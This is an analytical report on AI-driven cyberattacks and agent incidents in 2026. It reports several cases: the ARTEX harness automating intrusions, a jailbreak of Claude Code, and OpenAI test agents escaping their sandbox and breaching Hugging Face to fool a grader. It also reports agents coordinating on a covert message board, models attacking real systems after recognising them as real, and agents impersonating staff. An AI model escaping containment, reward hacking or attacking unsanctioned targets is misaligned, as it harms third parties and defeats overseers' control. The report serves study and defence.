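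Anthropic gave a limited group the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. It is only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. On one benchmark of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. A US government order soon temporarily suspended access to both new models. In October, Anthropic expanded its access scheme for security professionals, who can now apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1.

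Because the restriction on hacking largely remained, the release of Fable 5 did not test what would happen if everyone could use Mythos Preview's hacking skills freely. The absence of a sudden catastrophe after June is therefore weak evidence that the original restriction was unnecessary. It is also weak evidence that the restriction worked, since nobody knows what attackers would have done without it.

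In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. OpenAI now says that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many such systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release of Astra on 3 September and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level higher than the company's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can, without human help, either develop working zero-day exploits for many important, well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal.

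OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections against misuse, so the leading companies now rely more on blocking dangerous requests and checking who is asking than on withholding a model entirely. Blocking requests and checking identities don't work for open-weight models, because users can run their own copies and remove the safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, since open-weight developers may take longer to match such an unusually large jump. In a joint test with its US counterpart, AISI found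 that Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, still trailed the leading American models.

A model's price may matter to attackers as much as its skill. At advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's corporate intrusion cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model did not get as far into the network. But an attacker looking for any neglected network, rather than one particular target, could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

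## ARTEX: AI-run intrusions with cheap models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each intrusion. The attackers first had to jailbreak Claude, according to Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*. Because Claude ran on Anthropic's own service, the company could spot the campaign and ban the accounts.

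A year later, neither obstacle mattered much. Criminals and spies were running similar campaigns with ARTEX, a free harness, mostly using Chinese models that cost very little and rarely refused requests.

### How ARTEX works

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. It was meant for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the operator supplies a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. The agents record what they find in a shared graph, so they can build on each other's discoveries. A reporter agent then writes up the results for the operator.

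ARTEX contains no model of its own. It can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Operators can also use open-weight models altered to remove their safeguards. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that, as a result, no single company's safety controls limit ARTEX and no single company's records show all of its activity.

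ARTEX is the best known of several such harnesses. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes another, Cairn, whose agents repeatedly observe their surroundings, assess what they know, choose a step and carry it out. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google saw attackers use Cairn against targets including the US aerospace sector. The internet-scanning company Censys found a third harness, CyberStrikeAI, on 70 of the servers that ran ARTEX. Operators seem to treat these tools as interchangeable, so removing ARTEX alone would probably achieve little.

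### From one developer to state hackers

Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. Google's incident responders have seen it since late August, and the FBI says malicious use began in August or earlier. The security firm CrowdStrike first reported it publicly on 7 October. The developer withdrew the code the next day, saying it was only for authorised tests, but others had already copied it. By late November the security firm Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants. A Chinese security company, ThreatBook, had claimed ownership and begun selling a version called ARTEX Pro, though Microsoft does not link the company to any attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

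CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks run by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. On 25 November, Microsoft named six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools. They included two North Korean groups and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had earlier broken into at least eight American telecommunications providers.

The number of ARTEX servers is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) identified 1,608 live, publicly reachable consoles. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Censys counted 1,465, but about 650 of those were in two blocks of identical hosting, leaving about 815 that look like separate installations. Censys found other tools that it classes as threats on only 155 servers, and some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers, although TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools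 leaked online* (2026) calls all the servers malicious. The counts also miss private installations, so the true number of criminal users could be higher or lower.

### Banks and a backup company

CrowdStrike reported in October that a Chinese-speaking thief had stolen customer data from South Korean financial firms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the thief got into one bank through a service brokers used to check loan applications, and into another through a system for employees' mobile work. Shinhan Bank reported 25,000 people affected and Yegaram Savings Bank 40,000. The FBI puts the total for the campaign at about 67,000.

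The thief ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a cheap Chinese model. Press reports say the thief also used Claude. But Claude Code is a harness that can run other companies' models, and the thief used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for some sessions in it. A report that an attacker used Claude Code therefore doesn't establish that they used Anthropic's model.

A second South Korean case may be much larger. Police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can appear in many records.

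In October, a Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 broke into ConnectWise, whose software backs up other firms' Microsoft 365 data. The software had standing permission to enter each customer's tenant, the separate space Microsoft gives every organisation. With the software's stolen credentials, the attackers could sign in without any employee's password, and they tried this on more than 2,250 tenants.

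Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes that number as tenants the attackers could access, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) correctly notes that it counts attempts. The security firm Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October and saw more than 300 succeed a day later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. ConnectWise has pointed out that even those sign-ins do not prove that the attackers took data.

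How much the agents contributed is also unclear. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers obtained the credentials, which was the most important step. Huntress noticed that the attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, and thought this looked like "a script working from a target list". A conventional program could have done this. Automation helped Storm-0940 much less where it had no stolen credentials. Its password-guessing campaign made more than 151,000 attempts on 327 accounts at eight organisations and got into none of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) mistakenly gives the guessing campaign's peak speed, 2,900 attempts a minute, as the speed of the sign-ins to ConnectWise's customers.

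Other Storm-0940 intrusions were more successful. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that, according to Microsoft, most of the group's attempts failed, but it gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations. In several cases it gained this access less than three hours after choosing the target.

### Two hundred targets in eleven days

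Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, began using ARTEX on 17 October. Over 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers acted inside the networks of nine of these organisations and installed a backdoor, a hidden way back in.

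CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That figure also includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded, so it is an estimate, with nine as the minimum. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* adds that some attacks on Korean foreign-policy bodies succeeded, but CrowdStrike did not name the victims or describe the damage.

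An attack on a Greek government body shows how the human operator and the agent divided the work. The operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's user directory, which contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's mail. In one mailbox it found settings for the organisation's remote-access system. The attackers used these settings, along with a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak, to enter the internal network. This account comes from Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike did not name the victim. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects the case to a breach at the Greek foreign ministry. An official blamed that breach on a known Chinese group, but the link to Vapor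 Panda is the newspaper's inference.

The most prominent government cases are the least certain. The European Commission confirmed that an AI-driven attack took some of its systems offline, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists the incident among reported uses of ARTEX. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* attributes it to ARTEX outright and says the Commission shut down its personnel and medical reimbursement systems. The same article says that whoever stole data from the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies "apparently" used ARTEX. Pplware's *O que é o Artex?* (2026) traces the CIA claim to a British newspaper, The Independent, rather than to any official. The FBI's advisory of 13 November names no government department as a confirmed victim. The Commission case is reasonably good evidence of an AI-run attack on a government,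 probably using ARTEX. The American cases are weak evidence unless an agency confirms them.

### What the attackers' own consoles recorded

Most of these accounts rely on what victims and security companies could see from outside. Check Point, a security firm, also saw the attackers' side because ten misconfigured ARTEX consoles had left their full databases open. The databases held the operators' instructions, the agents' messages and the results. Attackers seldom leave such complete records of their failures, but the people behind ten badly secured consoles may not be typical, and skilled spies are probably rarer among them than among users overall.

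Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) and Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, relay the results of three campaigns:

| What the operator wanted | Targets or objectives | Duration | What the agents collected | What was usable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 services | About two weeks | More than 300 certificates | 3 |
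| Logins for mobile games | 13 sites | About 5 days | More than 190,000 sets of login data | About 6,000 (estimate) |
| Cryptocurrency | 292 objectives | 4 days | 230 security findings | $0 |

The agents were good at breaking into systems but had much more trouble turning that access into money. They took over servers, opened databases and found cloud credentials, and in one case they planned and carried out a supply-chain attack without direction. In the cryptocurrency campaign, they produced 400,791 messages, about 1,370 per objective, and stole nothing. They sometimes took a successful reply from a website as proof that a theft had worked.

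An operator can fail many times and still spend only a few hundred dollars, though. The certificate campaign used about 36 billion tokens, and Check Point put the cost of the models at $700 to $1,500. That is $230 to $500 per usable certificate, and 2 to 4 cents per million tokens. At the same price, the 1.4 billion input tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents used in one intrusion would have cost roughly $27 to $58. The actual cost could be higher, because other agents also used tokens, or lower, because the group may have run the models on its own hardware.

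Some attackers avoid even this expense by stealing API keys, the credentials that give access to paid AI models. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy servers, which look like popular AI services, recorded ARTEX agents searching for these keys. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents checked each stolen key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which they used to run more searches. Amazon could follow the campaign because the agents sent their working notes to the decoys. It could not verify the successes they recorded elsewhere, and the cryptocurrency case is a good reason to doubt some of them.

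### Why sources disagree about autonomy

Google's statements on autonomy look contradictory. In September, it said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Rohit Nambiar, a Google threat researcher, told iTnews that there was still no evidence of hacking with humans fully out of the loop. On 16 November, Google reported that attackers had "for the first time" automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities without a human in the loop.

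Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google found running on an exposed server. When the makers of a popular web application publish a fix, the system compares the old and new code, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it. No person takes part in those steps, but somebody built the system and apparently favoured French websites. Google still expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

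Other companies differ on how much of an attack AI has automated. Cisco Talos says it has seen these harnesses automate the full attack chain, but it also predicts that they will later be able to move through a network and steal data by themselves, so its "full" chain appears to end before those stages. The security firm Sysdig had already described JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in which it believed an AI agent did everything from the break-in onwards, according to a summary by the consultancy Ankura.

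The attackers also differ in how much they leave to the agents. The criminals Check Point described mostly set a goal and occasionally asked for updates. Vapor Panda's operator intervened at decision points, and once told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protection. In a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which the security firm Kaspersky investigated, people broke in by hand and waited two weeks before installing an agent. Gaining control of the network's administrator accounts then took three to four days. In all these cases, people chose the victims or at least the kind of victim, whereas OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without anyone ordering it.

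Even the cryptocurrency campaign had some human direction. Gibson reports that the operator gave no further prompts after setting the goals, whereas Spider's Web says the operator let the agents pick new victims after the first attempts earned nothing. In either account, one person could direct far more activity than before. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. For defenders, that difference in speed matters more than whether a human was still involved.

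### Old techniques, present danger

AI-run intrusions have exposed the data of tens of thousands of bank customers and reached foreign ministries, and several states and criminal groups now use them routinely. In June 2026, critics could still point out that most of the feared effects of hacking models had not happened, unlike the Instagram takeovers. Anyone who prioritizes near-term harm now has to count both hijacked agents and AI-driven hacking.

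But the attackers did not need dramatic new abilities. "There's nothing new under the sun here," Meyers told ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026). Microsoft and Google agree that the agents used familiar tools, stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Some of the victims would surely have suffered a breach anyway, but none of the reports estimates how many.

AI probably made the largest difference to organisations that attackers would previously have ignored. The FBI warns that ARTEX is especially good at finding overlooked systems, such as supplier portals, old services and internal staff tools. Searching hundreds of these for a forgotten password used to take more labour than most were worth. Elze's advice that a vulnerability matters only if the attack is worth the effort still holds, but ARTEX has greatly reduced that effort. Vapor Panda, for example, had spied on governments and energy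 companies for years, but added pharmaceutical, semiconductor, nuclear and defence companies to its targets only once it had AI agents.

The same speed makes the attacks easy to notice. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests, retries faster than any person could and sometimes leaves its own name in files and accounts. The UK's NCSC says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", and both the NCSC and Google expect later versions to hide better. Detection helps only if somebody can react in time. In one intrusion, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for credentials to taking data from a company's store of secrets. Controls that act automatically, such as limits on sign-in attempts and credentials that expire quickly, are therefore more useful than an alarm alone. Lockouts stopped almost 98% of Storm-0940's password guesses, and replacing old keys would probably have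 stopped the Greek attack at its first step.

exploit_agent is a partial exception to the pattern of old techniques. Comparing a program before and after a fix is an old method, but it used to require an expert for each flaw. If such systems work reliably, organisations that take weeks to install updates will be in much more danger. It is not clear that they do yet. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work.

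AI-run attacks also reach the AI tools that companies deploy. Amazon's key thieves targeted AI applications left exposed to the internet. According to Coin Insider, Google described a suspected North Korean group that, once inside a company, changed Claude Code's settings so that it could download a backdoor when a developer started it. Both attacks exploited badly protected AI tools without needing prompt injection.

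### How much time restriction buys

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview could not have prevented these attacks, because the ARTEX operators worked mainly with weaker models that anyone could use cheaply. Check Point found that Chinese models dominated across the ten consoles, with DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family the most common. The FBI attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its ability, its low cost and the lack of visible safeguards when an attacker presents the work as penetration testing. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, documented another attacker in 2026 who used DeepSeek as the reasoning engine in a different harness.

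One episode in Check Point's records gives some support to the case for safeguards. Three of the ten consoles had American models set up, and on one of them Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused some of the operator's requests. The operator switched to more permissive Chinese models, so the refusals did not end the campaign. They may still have limited it, because a stronger model might have turned more break-ins into thefts. Some agents, for example, mistook a website's reply for stolen money, a mistake better models may well avoid. Nobody has tested this, but if cheap models can already do this much damage, the same operators would very likely do more with an unrestricted frontier model.

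Gray Swan reported that Claude refused no requests when researchers ran it inside the company's own harness, ARTEMIS, in an authorised test, even without a jailbreak. Attackers can also get around account bans by using other people's accounts. Google described underground shops that resell stolen access to AI models, and victims whose fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. A developer that withholds a model or checks its customers' identities therefore also has to stop thieves from using a legitimate customer's access.

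Restricting the strongest models delays the spread of hacking skills that only they have, but only for a time. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 found that a gap remained between it and the strongest models. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, the advantage from restricting it in April would have ended by November.

It could also last considerably longer, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend. If open-weight models keep trailing that trend by the same distance, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's figure widens this range to 7 to 20 months. The estimate assumes that progress continues at its earlier pace, but recent progress has been faster, so the shorter end seems more likely.

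A delay of that length is worth having if defenders use it to repair important software, but it does nothing to prevent the kind of attack ARTEX runs, because the necessary models were already cheap and public when the harness appeared in July.

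## OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets programmers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test. Unlike the victims of the ARTEX attacks, Hugging Face was not a target chosen by a person.

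The test was ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploit-writing tasks that Anthropic had also used on Mythos Preview. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' maximum hacking ability.

### How the agents got online

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents could reach one shared internal service, Artifactory, which supplied them with software packages. The service had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about, and on 8 July agents used one of them to reach the public internet.

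Besides that zero-day, the incident involved more ordinary mistakes. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's tests had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but OpenAI had given them all the same login for the package service. Since May, some had used it to leave notes for others.

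OpenAI also had warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network on 27 June, and that the staff on call let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package service offline, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes they had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents built a new message board by a different method. Responders had seen the first board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response did not grasp its significance.

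### What they did at Hugging Face

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. They found working login credentials that some of its users had accidentally exposed online, then uploaded a dataset designed to make the company's servers leak secrets when they processed it. A second technique let the agents run their own code on those servers.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They went from the first server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the public models and datasets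 that its users download.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it uses a language model to pick out real threats among its security alerts. It first tried commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell whether the attack data came from an investigator or an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Restrictions on using AI models for hacking can therefore slow down defenders during an attack, at least until the model's supplier recognises them as defenders.

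When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating separate agent activity in its own network. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The discovery came a week after the break-in, which Hugging Face had already contained.

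OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to get the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a somewhat different conclusion after six days at OpenAI. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.) They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the secret strings that counted as answers, but wrongly expected the automated grader to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the grader.

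Either motive is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI later found that it had unknowingly rewarded similar shortcuts during training.

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the package service from its test environment. It now runs high-risk tests inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network restriction. Another system monitors the models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI believes it would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A new rule may matter more, because staff had received an alert in June and let the test continue. Under the rule, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The agents had done most of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face has arranged for serious alerts to reach someone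 within minutes on any day of the week. It also closed the flaws in its dataset processing and replaced credentials.

### Similar incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. This time the cause was a configuration mistake. The test machines at Irregular, an outside testing company, had internet access, but Anthropic had told Claude that they had none.

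Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

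Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a flaw at another company after the same mistake at Irregular. Irregular told Reuters that this involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also attacked a real website because of Irregular's error. Google had known of similar cases since July but disclosed them only in September, when The Wall Street Journal asked (Willison, 2026). Google's reason for the delay was that its model had done no harm and had stopped once it recognised a real company.

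Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. That fairly describes most of what happened, since Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on in all four runs after recognising that the system was real. OpenAI's agents had even less excuse, since they knew, according to Wijk and colleagues, that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

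DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that OpenAI's known incidents are also much larger than those of the other companies. For example, OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages on a German programmers' wiki. In late September, OpenAI expected checking all the cases and notifying those affected to take months, so the full extent may still be unclear.

The developers or their contractors set the tests, and no criminal or spy directed the agents, so these incidents do not belong in a count of AI-assisted crime.

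### The Trajectory Labs test against Epoch AI

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task to test whether they would break rules even with the model's normal safeguards on. The agents had to obtain the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that their instructions repeatedly told them "NEVER" to stop or give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that nobody told them to hack a website or impersonate anyone.

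On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrator passwords and private test records. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy, along with a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that over the next three hours the agents made 36,411 requests to the decoy and sent 487 messages, some while posing as real Epoch employees. Each agent averaged about five requests a minute, which is a measure of persistence more than danger because Epoch had planted the decoy to attract them. The agents also made more than 200 attempts to open the FrontierMath records.

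Trajectory Labs discovered the attack by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents recognised that it was a copy, found the real site's address and went back to it. Epoch then agreed to take part in further tests, in which the agents sent more than 65,000 requests. Trajectory Labs suspended the work on 2 November and admitted failings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent. TecnoAndroid describes one successful theft of credentials, which happened on a deliberately vulnerable copy.

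Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI has stressed that it did not verify this independently. The identification is probably right, since Trajectory Labs ran the agents and should know which model it used, but headlines about Gemini rely on that company's statement alone.

Like OpenAI's agents, Trajectory Labs' agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board and traded methods of attack. But OpenAI had set impossible tasks by accident, whereas Trajectory Labs chose one deliberately and added constant pressure to continue, so its test can't show how often agents misbehave in normal use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness. The Trajectory Labs test makes that finding less reassuring, because its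 agents attacked even with the safeguards of an ordinary commercial service.

### Why neither side can claim these cases

*Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic, called the OpenAI affair an avoidable failure of security and governance. He also warned that talk of agent "civilisations" would turn it into "AI-safety theater". OpenAI called the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". Both descriptions fit, since better-designed tasks, a proper response to the June alert or fewer exposed passwords might have prevented the break-in, but a weaker model with the same opportunities would probably not have found new flaws in the package service and then moved through another company's servers.

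The usual remedies for either risk would have done little here. Withholding a powerful model from the public protects against misuse by outsiders, but OpenAI's research model was never public. Training agents to ignore injected instructions would not have stopped Claude from attacking what it took to be its assigned target. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a common pattern in which people set the objective and the agents improvised the means.

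### Whether capability multiplies ordinary mistakes

If the two risks multiply, the expected damage depends on how often a boundary fails, how often the agent crosses it, and how much harm the agent can do on the other side. Suppose a test environment leaks once in 100 runs. An agent that exploits one leak in ten causes an incident every 1,000 runs on average. An agent that exploits every leak causes one every 100 runs, or ten times as many incidents, even though the environment leaks equally often.

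The closest thing to a test of this comes from an accident at AISI in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given all of them internet access on purpose, so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. Some went on to act against real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
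|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

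This is weak evidence that a stronger model makes the same lax setup more dangerous. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and in some runs faulty instructions made the exercise look unsolvable by legitimate means. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a strong hacker, but it broke the rules in 3% of its runs, compared with 21% for Mythos 5. The Sol figure represents only one run, too few for a reliable comparison. Still, the gap suggests that a model's willingness to break rules matters as well as its skill, as does the fact that the research model at Anthropic stopped by itself.

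OpenAI's case shows that multiplication is also too simple. The Claude and Meta models went through a connection that people had left open, while OpenAI's models made their own. A more capable agent can therefore get started from a smaller mistake. Sharing one login among isolated agents might have been harmless with models that could not exploit it, but it was a serious weakness with OpenAI's models.

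The danger is harder to judge in advance when agents work in groups. According to *OpenAI models escaped a cyber test*, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 "High" rather than "Critical" for hacking because the model could not reliably attack well-protected targets alone. At Hugging Face, it worked alongside a stronger model. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

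The evidence is good enough to conclude that ordinary security mistakes do more damage as models improve, though nobody has measured how much more. Measuring this would require running many models repeatedly in the same sealed environment with the same security flaws. People who worry mainly about models that hack therefore have a strong reason to care about basic problems such as shared logins and unanswered alerts.

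### A hijacked agent that is also a skilled hacker

The same reasoning suggests a worse case, in which an outsider hijacks an agent that can hack. Cline's bot only had to run a program, and the attacker's code carried out the rest of the attack. A more skilled agent might need only a goal, and could then look for weaknesses itself from inside the company's network, with an employee's permissions. So far, no known incident clearly fits this case, although Binance has disclosed too little about its incident to rule it out.

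Researchers have seen parts of it separately. At Hugging Face, messages from other agents led agents with strong hacking skills to join an attack that no person had ordered. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined. This resembles indirect prompt injection, but the messages came from agents with the same aim, and agents would probably be more likely to resist a stranger's instructions. In AISI's exercise, an agent tried unsuccessfully to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

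Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* suggests that a hijacker might not need to tell an agent to hack. In its experiments, agents built on public models, with standard tools and common kinds of prompt, exploited flaws, disabled security software and smuggled out secrets without being told to. Because Irregular designed the scenarios, the experiments show that such behaviour is possible in a workplace setting, but not that it is common.

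The combined attack is less likely against an ordinary email assistant because some of the strongest models are also among the hardest to hijack, and because public versions such as Claude Fable 5 restrict hacking.

Security teams have less of this protection, because they can get models with fewer restrictions and because, as Friendly Fire showed, the code they ask agents to review can itself be an attack. Keeping live passwords and other machines out of an agent's reach therefore matters even more for them.

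## Does concern about hacking models take effort from agent security?

Keeping passwords out of an agent's reach helps against both hijackers and AI-driven intruders. But critics complain that, since April 2026, alarm about hacking models has drawn effort away from agent security. Governments have clearly treated the two risks differently, though evidence that anyone stopped securing agents as a result is much harder to find.

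### Whether one fear crowds out another

The closest experiments tested an older version of the argument, in which some critics say that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran these three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK between February and June 2024, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

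Three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read about AI catastrophes, another about AI's present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

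Reading about catastrophes raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably lower their concern about present harms, which they still considered more likely.

The paper's title slightly overstates its results. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as we would expect if the reading had distracted them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the large number of tests. But in the third and largest experiment, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing present harms too.

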